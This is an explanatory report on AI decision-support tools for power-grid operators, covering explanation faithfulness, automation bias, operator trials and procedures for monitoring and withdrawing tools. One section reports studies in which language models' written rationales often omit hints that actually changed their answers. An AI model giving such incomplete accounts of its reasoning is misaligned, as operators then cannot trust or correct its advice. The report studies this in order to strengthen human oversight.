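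A counterfactual explanation is more useful to operators if it changes something they control, such as a switch position or the timing of an outage, than if it changes demand at node 3, which they can't raise at will.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation describes what determined the model's output. An explanation can sound plausible to someone who knows the subject without being faithful. An engineer can test for this by changing the factor the explanation cites, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the output changes.

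In the three-node grid, suppose a tool recommends moving 40 MW of generation and gives the overload on line 1-3 as the reason. The line is 5 MW over its normal limit of 175 MW, so the explanation is convincing. An engineer can test it by raising that limit to 185 MW in a copy of the model. The overload disappears, but the tool still recommends 40 MW. The engineer then restores the limit and raises the emergency limit of line 1-2 from 200 to 210 MW, and the recommendation falls to 30 MW. The recommendation therefore depends on what line 1-2 would carry if line 1-3 tripped, not on the overload given in the explanation.

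An operator who believed the first explanation might cancel the move as soon as the overload cleared, leaving the grid without N-1 security.

Relaxing one limit at a time can mislead. If two limits each required a 40 MW move, relaxing either one alone would change nothing even though both matter, so it is worth relaxing them together too. The changed case should also be physically possible. Raising the load reading while leaving the line flows unchanged would test how the model handles contradictory data rather than how it uses load.

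### Rationales written by language models

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any recommendation, even if that reason played no part in it. Researchers test whether models disclose what influenced them by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning mentioned it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the working text that models write before answering, but in only 28.6% of the answers themselves, which are normally all an operator would see. The exact rates are uncertain, since Young reports that different ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

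Asking models to be more open about their reasoning can make them less reliable. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of all trials, including those where the hint had no effect. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to report any hints raised the figure to 100%, but they then also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 points.

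A control-room request can contain a hint too. Suppose an operator asks for a plan and adds that the shift leader would rather not open a certain line, and the assistant recommends redispatch, citing voltage. To test the rationale, the operator or an engineer can send the request several times with the remark and several times without it. If the recommendation differs between the two sets, the remark influenced it and the rationale left that out. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies a related test to 16 leading models, checking whether each written step is necessary for the answer and whether it is sufficient.

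One study has compared rationales with human ones on a grid task. Arka, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs*, simulated a disaster that disables most of the grid's phasor measurement units, devices that take precisely timed readings of voltage and current. A conventional optimiser proposes which units to repair first, a language model explains the plan, and an operator approves or changes it. Ordinary code gives each zone of the grid a priority:

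priority = α × importance + β × (1 − share of nodes the working units cover)

A person wrote a reference rationale for each of eight repair rounds from the same scores, budgets and coverage figures that the language model received. The researchers judged all eight of the model's rationales consistent with the references and found no invented device numbers or budgets. This comparison, which they call a faithfulness check, mainly shows that the model summarised its data correctly.

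According to the human reference for one round, zone 0 received no repairs because it had the lowest priority score. The model's rationale is that the repairs went to the zones with the poorest coverage. The researchers counted the two explanations as consistent, but they give different reasons, because a zone can also score low by being unimportant. Rerunning the round with a different importance for zone 0 would show which reason was right, but the researchers didn't do this. They also didn't test whether the rationales would expose a wrong score, since the human and the model worked from the same figures, or whether operators who read the rationales would make better decisions.

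As in the Greek digital twin, the more dependable part of this design is the trace of each tool's inputs and outputs.

### Readable models or well-tested ones

Researchers disagree about how much of this effort is worthwhile. One side wants models that people can understand from the start. Dmitruka and Freivalds cite a growing argument that such models are preferable in high-stakes work when they perform about as well as opaque ones. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, who include staff of the grid companies RTE and TenneT, take a similar view in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (2025). They propose breaking large decisions into parts, such as a goal of reducing a region's load by 20% and the steps that achieve it. They point out that operators, managers, regulators and accident investigators all need to understand a model. They also argue that simple explanations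 require blind trust, whereas exploring the system would let operators base their trust on experience.

Others put more weight on whether the output is right. Donti lists four ways to make power-system models safer: recognisable components, verification of the model's behaviour, enforced limits and better data. Only the first makes the model itself easier to read. Supporters of this approach could also argue that operators rely on AC power-flow solvers because engineers have tested them for decades, even though few operators could follow the iterations. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) takes the middle position that explainability is necessary but not sufficient for operators to trust AI.

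The choice between an opaque model and a readable one depends on whether an independent check exists. A power-flow solver can test a redispatch proposal in seconds, so an opaque model is acceptable for redispatch if it has good limits and a good check. Even a readable model needs that check. The case for a readable model is much stronger for predicting transformer failures, because no similar calculation can confirm that a transformer will fail next year, and confirmed faults are too scarce to validate a complicated model well or give it much advantage over a simple one.

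### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it improves decisions. Ideally, it leads people to follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. Most recent experiments find only the first effect.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants also saw the separate assessment from each source. The researchers made the AI right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no sign that its advice was correct. Participants still followed the advice more when they saw agreement, and seeing disagreement didn't change their decisions. Written explanations raised accuracy only because they led people to follow an AI that was usually right. They did not help people recognise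 wrong advice. Engineers could likewise trust a transformer assessment too much when a screen shows that a gas model and a temperature model agree, unless they know that the two models make unrelated errors.

Doctors showed a similar pattern in a higher-stakes study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In it, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to the correct answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they didn't. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought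 a source supported it. The numbers are small, and the results are only associations because supportive sources were not assigned at random. Maintenance assistants that cite standards could pose the same risk, because a genuine clause can accompany a wrong diagnosis.

Crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, can react differently from experts. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 crowd workers on judging whether a tutor had praised a student well. The table gives the share of wrong answers on the tasks where the AI was wrong.

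| What participants saw | Tutors | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% |
| AI's answer | 66% | 76% |
| Answer and highlighted text | 65% | 79% |
| Answer and written reasoning | 75% | 80% |
| All three | 72% | 84% |

Written reasoning significantly increased reliance on wrong advice, while highlighting did not. Neither improved overall accuracy, and both made the tasks take longer. The tutors rejected more wrong advice than the crowd workers did, but also more correct advice, so their accuracy was lower (71% against 75%). *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes the same tendency among radiologists, with experienced ones more likely to ignore correct advice and novices more likely to follow wrong advice.

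It is risky to base designs for operators on the usual experiments, because few of them test experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 studies of reliance on AI used lay people or crowd workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that only 12 of 41 papers tested the experts the system was meant for. It also found weak or no evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that crowd workers have little reason to check the advice because they earn more by finishing quickly.

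Expertise does not fully protect people from wrong AI advice. The physicians in Chanda's study were answering questions from their own field, yet they gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not undo the harm. Operators may be harder to mislead than crowd workers because they know their grid and are accountable for the result, but they have less time than these physicians to check a source.

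## Giving the operator a real decision, and what tests with operators found

Even expert operators can approve wrong advice, especially from a tool that is nearly always right. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations describes operators who begin by checking each recommendation and end up just pressing the button to approve it. They can still refuse, but they no longer look for reasons to. Grid companies can slow this change by adjusting how a tool presents its advice, how often it interrupts operators and how they train. A few research groups have tested such tools with the people who might use them.

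### How approval becomes a habit

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. Operators who catch 90% of the errors let 2 through. If habit lowers the share they catch to 40%, they let 12 through. A more accurate tool may not help if operators trust it more and catch fewer of its errors. If a new version makes only 10 errors but operators catch 40% of them, 6 wrong actions reach the grid instead of 2.

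The habit of skipping checks is understandable. At three minutes each, 1,000 checks take 50 hours and catch 18 errors, or nearly three hours per error. An operator who handles five recommendations a shift sees a wrong one about once every ten shifts. In the other nine, skipping the checks saves time and does no harm, so the operator comes to think checking is unnecessary.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias leads people both to act on a machine's wrong advice and to overlook problems it fails to flag. An approval step does not prevent the second error, because when the tool misses an overload, the operator has nothing to approve. Conventional alarms and contingency analysis therefore have to keep running alongside the tool.

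The same publication cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Dispatch operators will similarly be less likely to reject a flawed plan if they can approve it with one click but must write a justification to refuse it. They should be able to refuse just as quickly and give the reason afterwards.

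*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues more broadly that people can keep the final decision while the system changes what they pay attention to, how confident they are and who seems responsible. Software should run the power-flow and N-1 checks on every proposal automatically, since it will do the thousandth check as thoroughly as the first. This reduces the load on the operator's attention, so they can concentrate on information the solver doesn't have.

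### Several plans instead of one recommendation

An operator given a single recommendation can do little except accept or reject it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed an alternative called evaluative AI. The tool may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend any. The person chooses which option to examine, and the tool supplies the evidence for and against it.

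TenneT's GridOptions applies this idea to congestion, the overloading of lines. It proposes switching actions for the coming day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe such actions as still largely unused against congestion. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded operators using the tool and divided their work into 20 small steps, which come down to these:

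1. The operator decides to study the next day's congestion, opens the tool and chooses the day and the version of the grid data.
2. The tool shows an overview of the default strategy, and the operator finds the hours with congestion.
3. The operator opens a detailed table to see which lines or transformers are overloaded and by how much.
4. The operator decides that remedial action is needed and adds the tool's alternative strategies to the overview.
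5. The operator compares the strategies, picks the one that looks best and checks the loading of individual lines under it.
6. The operator opens a drawing of the substation to see exactly which switches to operate.

The operator carries out the plan, usually by giving switching orders over the telephone. The sequence of steps is useful because the operator has to understand the congestion before seeing any solution.

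An invented example shows what several plans can add:

| Plan | Highest line loading | Switching actions | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 108% | 0 | None |
| A | 98% | 1 | Substation 1 |
| B | 91% | 3 | Substation 1 |
| C | 94% | 4 | Substation 2 |

Plan A is simple but leaves almost no margin, while plan B takes more work and leaves more margin. A search for the best scores alone would discard plan C because plan B has a lower loading and fewer actions. GridOptions searches for plans that differ in kind as well as score, so it could keep plan C, which would be the right choice if a crew were working at substation 1.

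Waiting should also appear as an option. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), a design study by staff at RTE, describes an operator who starts work at 7:00 with two forecast problems. One could overload lines in one area at 9:00, and three actions could correct it. The other could occur in another area at 8:30, and only one action would prevent it, so the operator must decide on it soon. By 8:00 a new simulation may show that the 9:00 problem has disappeared, in which case waiting was the best decision. A list of plans should therefore give the latest time each can start.

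GridOptions still lacks several features that would give operators more influence. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that operators can't enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's, and that the tool doesn't estimate its own uncertainty. They also suggest alerting operators whenever it proposes an action they have not seen before. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, call the present arrangement one-way assistance and want operators and tools to refine plans together.

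Operators' refusals can also improve the plans. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) asked operators whether they would switch to proposed grid arrangements and, if not, why. The researchers, from the grid companies Elia and TenneT and a German research centre, turned the answers into constraints for the optimiser, so that operators would not have to repeat a good objection.

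Experiments have given conflicting results on whether showing people evidence for and against each option improves their decisions. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that such evidence made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI than a recommendation did, although they also ignored slightly more good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement. Participants who received evidence took longer to decide, and many barely engaged with it. Neither experiment involved power grids. Operators have more reason than most participants to read the evidence, but a tired operator could still get into the habit of choosing the option in the top row of the table.

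### Recording the operator's own judgement first

People give too much weight to the first piece of information they see, a bias called anchoring. One remedy is to have operators record their own view before they see any plans, such as which line worries them most and what they would do about it. Researchers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they see or accept the machine's answer.

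In the three-node grid, an operator who looks only at the overloaded line might write down a move of 15 MW, which is enough to clear the overload. The tool then proposes 40 MW. The difference prompts the operator to ask about the other 25 MW, which covers the possible loss of line 1-3. If the tool had proposed 15 MW and the operator had written 40 MW, the comparison would have exposed a dangerous omission by the tool.

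This takes perhaps a minute, which is acceptable when planning for the next day but not always during a fault. Operators can also fall into the habit of typing whatever gets them to the next screen. A company could require it only for actions with serious consequences and a random sample of the rest. People who have committed to an answer may also look for evidence that supports it, so the screen should make it easy for them to change their minds.

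### Referring uncertain cases to a person

Operators can't check every recommendation thoroughly, so a tool can flag the ones with the lowest confidence. Suppose it flags 100 of its 1,000 recommendations, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. The table uses the earlier figures, in which a full check catches 90% of errors and a habitual check catches 40%.

| What operators do | Average number of wrong actions that pass |
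|---|---|
| Habitual check of all 1,000 | 12 |
| Full check of the flagged 100, habitual check of the rest | 4.5 |
| Full check of the flagged 100, no check of the rest | 6.5 |
| Full check of 100 flagged at random, habitual check of the rest | 11 |

The full checks now take five hours instead of 50. But if low confidence doesn't predict errors, flagging works little better than random selection. Flagging also does harm when operators treat the absence of a flag as approval and stop checking the other 900.

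A company should therefore compare a tool's confidence with its actual errors before choosing a threshold, including on unusual days, when a model may be wrong despite high confidence. Some tools, such as the line-fault assistant from State Grid's East China branch, withhold the recommendation when confidence is low. This prevents the operator from approving weak advice out of habit, but it also gives the operator less help with the hardest cases.

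### Early warnings and a limit on interruptions

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) tested this in one of RTE's competitions. AI agents ran a simulated grid alone, but could warn an imaginary operator when they had low confidence that their own actions would work.

An agent that warned constantly would be useless, so the researchers gave each one an attention budget with a maximum of 3. Each warning used 1, and the budget recovered by 1.5 a day while the agent stayed silent. An agent with a full budget could send three warnings in a row but then had to wait 16 hours to send another. The researchers set the ideal warning time at 35 minutes before a blackout, because an operator could still study the problem properly. They gave no credit for warnings in the last 10 minutes or more than an hour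 ahead. An agent lost 200 points for a blackout without a useful warning and gained 100 for avoiding the blackout.

The two best agents each completed 16 of 24 simulated weeks without a blackout. One gave a useful warning before five of its eight blackouts, and the other before four of its eight. Several of the blackouts without a useful warning came within minutes of losing a high-voltage line, too quickly for anyone to prepare. Before another, the second agent sent its last warning 75 minutes ahead and had used up its allowance of warnings, so it could not send a better-timed one.

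The agents also had to identify which of three regions was in danger. Judging by their scores, only one of the nine useful warnings had the right region. The best agent sent about 0.63 warnings a day, or roughly 80 in all, and only a small fraction of them came usefully before a blackout. Some of the others may have described real dangers that the agent then dealt with, but an operator would still have had to look into each one.

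Useful warnings were harder to produce for better agents. A simple rule that sends a warning when one line is out and another is overloaded gave useful warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for a program that did nothing, but in only 10 for one that took corrective action. Simulating further line outages raised these figures to 21 and 13. A capable agent solves the obvious problems itself, so the remaining failures are the ones a simple rule can't predict. A rule that works well for an early version of a tool may therefore become less useful as the tool improves.

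No operators took part in the competition. The budget is a sensible model of attention, but nobody has shown that 1.5 warnings a day is the right number, or that a person could rescue the grid in 35 minutes. AINETUS, a set of open-source tools from the AI4REALNET project, now includes software that predicts when an AI agent will fail (Bessa, *AINETUS*). Tests with operators could settle how early and how often the software should interrupt them.

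### One engineer in a simulated control room

The most detailed test with a person took place at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, which has a realistic replica of a control room. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes the test of ACAT, a prototype that uses a neural network to recommend how to restore N-1 security.

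In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tested ACAT with only one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience at several utilities. After a day that included training, he worked through seven scenarios on a 118-node grid, both with and without ACAT. He never saw the same scenario twice in a day. The researchers recorded his actions, his heart rate and his answers to questions about trust and workload.

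ACAT made no significant difference to how long he took. In one scenario, after the loss of a transformer, he took 918 seconds with the tool, compared with 468 on an earlier attempt without it, but his solution with the tool was better and changed the grid about half as much. The study counts changes as a penalty because redispatch costs money and every switching action carries some risk. On first attempts, his penalty in the live simulation was lower with ACAT in three of the seven scenarios and higher in four.

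The operator mostly distrusted ACAT. Across five scenarios, his average trust in it ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5, about a point below his trust in the written procedures. He had good reason to distrust it, because it recommended load shedding too often, when he solved every scenario without shedding load, and it never proposed switching lines or starting idle power stations. It also identified places by number, while operators know substations by name. He said interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem himself.

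His own worst slip came from changing a plan he had tested, not from bad advice. In one scenario with ACAT, the plan removed every limit breach in study mode. When he applied it to the live simulation, he left out the switching of a reactor because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough, and breaches remained. A control room could prevent this by transferring the tested plan directly to the switching screen and repeating the power-flow check whenever the operator changes it.

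PNNL then ran experiments on its operations engineering staff. In *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023) report that a person with the AI did at least as well as the participant without it in 57% of scenarios, and better than the AI alone in 83%. These comparisons use a penalty for the size of changes to generation and other continuous controls, and don't measure whether the grid ended up secure. On a separate measure, participants reduced the grid's total breaches of limits in 85% of scenarios.

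The 57% is weak evidence that the AI helps. People would match or beat their unaided result about half the time even if the tool made no difference, and if the researchers used the same seven scenarios as before, 57% is only four of them. The 83% is more informative because it suggests that an experienced person can usually improve on this AI's plan, as one would expect from the earlier complaints about load shedding.

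### Eight operators at TenneT

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested GridOptions in TenneT's control room with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator went through 11 prepared tasks, such as finding an overloaded line or opening a substation drawing. Three of the operators later carried out a few broader tasks without guidance and rated the tool.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
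|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust and acceptance | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and the other two asked for help more often. The three who worked freely followed the same sequence of steps, except that they sometimes skipped the drawings because they already knew which switches to operate.

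This is good evidence that operators can use the tool, which is more than ACAT achieved, but it does not show that they make better decisions with it. The prepared tasks had a known correct path, and the researchers measured whether operators could follow it. Viebahn and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI never gave poor advice during the test, so they could not tell whether operators would notice it.

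The ratings from three people need careful interpretation. The researchers picked two of them because they had done best on the prepared tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results. A workload of zero suggests that the scenarios were very calm. Viebahn led both the GridOptions development paper and this evaluation, so an independent test would strengthen the evidence.

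The trust score may be the most encouraging result. The operators had little experience of AI and were neutral about relying on it, but they thought it could support their work. Operators with that attitude are likely to keep checking the AI's advice. A trust score taken after two years of good advice would be more interesting, because operators might check less carefully by then.

### Better performance with less awareness

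A tool can improve an operator's results and still weaken situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this in a simulated control room for an industrial process. The tool detected anomalies and recommended responses, using reinforcement learning and a diagram that links faults, actions and outcomes by probability.

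The tool improved performance and reduced mental workload, but the researchers found that operators' situation awareness could fall as they came to depend on its guidance. In dispatch, operators with this problem might approve good plans all day and then be unable to take over when the tool fails, because they no longer know which lines are heavily loaded or why a switch is open.

This loss doesn't appear in scores for speed and accuracy, but researchers can detect it by pausing a simulation, hiding the screens and asking the operator which outage would be most dangerous at that moment. They can also switch the tool off without notice and measure how long the operator takes to find the next problem.

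Operators are aware of such risks. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who said that an increasingly volatile grid requires more active balancing and regarded automation as essential. They worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because they had worked with too many tools and with outdated systems. Fifteen replies can't represent a whole region's control rooms, and people with strong opinions may be more likely to answer a questionnaire. Still, the complaint about too many tools is consistent with the design study from RTE, which proposes replacing dozens of separate screens with a single list of tasks, each with its priority and the time left to complete it.

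### What small and calm tests can show

Small tests are good at finding design faults. One engineer was enough to discover that ACAT used the wrong names for substations. But small tests are poor at showing that an error is rare. If eight operators each receive one wrong recommendation and all eight refuse it, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, researchers would need 59 refusals in a row. Those refusals would have to be independent, so researchers could not test one cautious operator 59 times.

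Results from volunteers and hand-picked participants are probably better than they would be across a whole workforce. Calm scenarios probably improve the results too, because an operator with plenty of time can check advice that they would accept unchecked during a storm. On the other hand, a participant who has used a tool for only two days may trust it less than a colleague who has used it for a year, so the PNNL tests provide little evidence about habitual approval.

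A proper test has to include wrong advice on purpose, as *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) did in medicine. In that study, 35 physicians and other senior clinicians worked through 12 simulated emergencies, six of them with recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 75% and told participants only that it could occasionally make mistakes. None of the grid studies described here planted errors. ACAT's poor advice was accidental, and it was obvious enough for an expert to reject.

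Copying the medical design would not be enough, though, because an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time keeps people alert. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, an operator who sees 20 recommendations in a session has a 67% chance of seeing no errors. Companies would learn more by planting a few errors among many good recommendations in simulator sessions spread over months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to design experiments for this kind of repeated use.

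AI4REALNET may provide the next substantial results. According to CORDIS, its evaluation plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios across electricity, railways and air traffic, and includes trust, workload and user experience. The plan also includes simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures, so its scenarios would be less calm than TenneT's. According to Bessa's February 2026 presentation, the project planned to combine its software components at RTE in April and make further releases until it ends in March 2027. Neither CORDIS nor Bessa reports any results from operators yet. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that AINETUS is now available to users worldwide, so other grid companies could run their own tests.

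### Keeping the skill to work without the tool

An operator who can't solve a problem without the tool has no real power to refuse its advice. The 2020 design study from RTE lists over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms. Today's operators know their part of the grid in depth, but persuasive recommendations could gradually erode the knowledge they would need if the tool failed. Marot, Rozier and colleagues cite the well-known "ironies of automation" argument that people who supervise an automatic system need more skill than before, because the system leaves them the most difficult cases.

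Operators also get less practice. Suppose an operator used to resolve 200 overloads a year and the tool now handles 190 of them. The operator resolves the remaining 10 alone, and these are likely to be the hardest. The risk is greater for new operators, who can need months of manual study to learn an unfamiliar grid. That practice later lets them recognise situations quickly. If they rely on the tool from their first day, they may never gain the experience they need to notice when it is wrong.

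RTE's researchers recommend that operators train regularly and practise solving problems manually. On quiet shifts, a company can hide the tool's plans until the operator has worked out a solution, and then compare the two. Practice for emergencies should happen in a simulator, where operators can take over halfway through a switching plan. Operators also need feedback on their decisions, but the researchers point out that control rooms rarely follow up the consequences of an action. They suggest that an assistant could report how the grid developed afterwards, which would help operators learn from their own plans as well as the tool's.

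*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public and more realistic about AI. This suggests that training can reduce the bias, at least in the military, but doesn't prove it, since the two groups differ in other ways. The study also concludes that reducing over-reliance on AI doesn't automatically make people less likely to reject good advice.

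Simulator training should therefore score both accepting bad recommendations and refusing good ones. Suppose a session contains 40 good recommendations and 5 bad ones. An operator who refuses all 45 catches every error but gets nothing from the tool, while one who accepts all 45 is right 89% of the time but catches none of the errors. Instructors should review each case with the operator, including correct refusals, because the operator may have refused a bad plan for the wrong reason.

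None of the grid studies followed operators for long enough to measure how fast skill declines, so nobody can yet say how often this training is necessary. A company can find out by testing its operators on a set of simulated problems before it introduces the tool, then testing them on comparable problems, without the tool, every six months. If they become slower or miss more N-1 breaches, they need more time working without it.

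## Monitoring, auditing and withdrawing an AI tool in service

The tool needs regular testing, as its operators do, because a model that performs well in its first summer can become less accurate when a new line opens, a sensor ages or the vendor sends an update. Before anyone relies on the tool, the grid company has to decide what performance it requires and who can take the tool out of service.

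| Step | Work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The tool runs on live data, and staff on duty do not see its advice | Head of dispatch or maintenance starts it; an independent reviewer scores it |
| Acceptance limits | The company writes down the performance it requires | Head of dispatch or maintenance |
| Release | Staff may use the tool for named tasks until a set date | The same manager, in writing |
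| Monitoring | An engineer compares performance with the limits | Monitoring engineer investigates; shift leader or duty engineer can suspend |
| Re-test | The reviewer repeats the tests after every change | Independent reviewer recommends; the manager signs again |
| Withdrawal | The fallback takes over | Shift leader or duty engineer suspends; the manager decides whether the tool returns |

Someone who did not build or buy the tool should evaluate it. The tool should also be easier to stop than to restart. A shift leader who suspects a problem at night should be able to suspend it without first having to prove the problem exists.

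### From shadow mode to release

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from nine cybersecurity agencies led by the US agency CISA, recommends testing in stages. Tests start on computers built for testing, move to realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then reach live systems. Live testing can begin cautiously in shadow mode, with the tool's proposals hidden from the operator. A reviewer compares each proposal with what the operator did and runs both through a power flow and N-1 analysis. A difference does not necessarily mean that either made an error, since the operator may have known about something the tool did not, such as a repair crew.

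The first few weeks show what performance is realistic. The manager then signs the acceptance limits, and only later results count towards meeting them. Otherwise the project team could pick limits the tool has already met.

Suppose the company will accept at most one dangerous proposal in 1,000. If the true rate were at that limit, the chance of seeing none in n proposals would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 proposals. At 20 proposals a day, shadow mode would have to run for 150 days without a dangerous proposal to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. Even this assumes that the cases are independent, but 20 proposals from one hot afternoon would not be. A trial from October to March would also be weak evidence of how the tool performs in August.

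Shadow mode does not test the tool's plan on the grid, which responds only to the operator's action, so the reviewer has to simulate what the plan would have done. It also does not test whether operators would catch the tool's errors, because they never see its advice. The first release should therefore be narrow, such as "next-day switching proposals for the northern region, with all lines in service, until 30 June".

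If a transformer tool's alerts are hidden during a trial, a faulty transformer might stay in service while the reviewer records how accurate the alerts are. The reviewer should pass on any alert that suggests danger to people, even though this compromises part of the trial.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and false confidence

A model is less reliable on inputs unlike its training data. Checking each input against its usual range is a start, but it misses strange combinations. For two inputs, such as air temperature and load, software can calculate a distance that takes account of how they normally move together:

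d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here a and b are the numbers of standard deviations by which temperature and load differ from their averages, and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.9, a hot day with high load, where a and b are both 2, gives 4.2. A hot public holiday with below-average load, where a is 2 and b is −1, gives 45 because those two values rarely occur together, even though neither is remarkable alone. If the training data follow a bell curve, 1% of cases exceed 9.2, so a week in which 6% exceed it suggests that conditions have changed. Switch positions need a separate check, such as a comparison with the network arrangements in the training data.

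An AI tool's output can be wrong even when its inputs look normal, because the relationship between input and output can change. Stewart and colleagues point out that a data centre's load depends on its computing work, which ordinary forecasting variables such as the weather do not capture. A model trained before a large data centre opened could receive ordinary weather data and still forecast far too little load, and only a comparison with the actual load would reveal the error.

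Some tools estimate their own uncertainty, which engineers can compare with outcomes. AI4REALNET has worked on conformal prediction for this purpose, according to CORDIS. In its simplest form, the method uses past errors to set a range around each forecast. If 90% of recent forecasts were within 150 MW of the actual load, the next forecast comes with a range of 150 MW either side. If the share of outcomes inside the range falls to 70%, past errors are no longer a reliable guide to new ones and the ranges are too narrow.

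Engineers can check a dispatch tool's confidence in the same way. Suppose it gave 90% confidence to 200 plans, and 164 of them removed the overload without causing another breach. The expected number is 180, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 4.2. The shortfall of 16 is nearly four standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to chance. Engineers should also simulate the plans that operators refused and include the results. Counting only approved plans would overstate the tool's success rate, because operators had already rejected some of the bad ones.

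### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of proposals that operators refuse or change. It is easy to measure, and managers may take a low rate as a sign that the tool is good or a high rate as a sign that operators are alert. Suppose two control rooms each receive 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong.

| | Careful control room | Habitual control room |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals refused | 18 | 8 |
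| Good proposals refused | 20 | 30 |
| Override rate | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 2 | 12 |

The two rooms have the same refusal rate, but six times as many wrong actions reach the grid from the second. A refusal rate of 2% could mean that operators refused exactly the 20 wrong proposals, or refused 20 good ones and approved every error. A rate of 30% is also ambiguous. The tool may be poor, its plans may arrive too late to use, or operators may dislike it and refuse its proposals without checking them.

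Reviewing the refusals is more informative. In the careful room 47% of them were justified, compared with 21% in the habitual one. A random sample of approvals is less useful because errors among them are rare. A reviewer who checked 100 approvals from the habitual room would have more than a one-in-four chance of finding no errors. Approval times also help. If running the check and reading its result takes three minutes, an operator who approves after ten seconds has not completed the check, though a slow approval may only reflect an interruption. Planted errors in simulator training give the most direct measure.

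A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. It may follow an update, a new shift pattern or one bad plan that everybody heard about.

### A monitoring table for a dispatch tool

The thresholds below are illustrative. A company should set its own from shadow mode.

| Measure | Normal | Investigate | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the state estimate behind a proposal | Under 1 minute | Over 2 minutes | Over 5 minutes |
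| Proposals that fail the independent N-1 check, per week | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Inputs beyond the distance limit, per week | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Success of the last 200 plans with 90% confidence | 90% | 86% or less | 82% or less |
| Override rate, per month | 4% | Below 2% or above 8% | Never on this measure alone |
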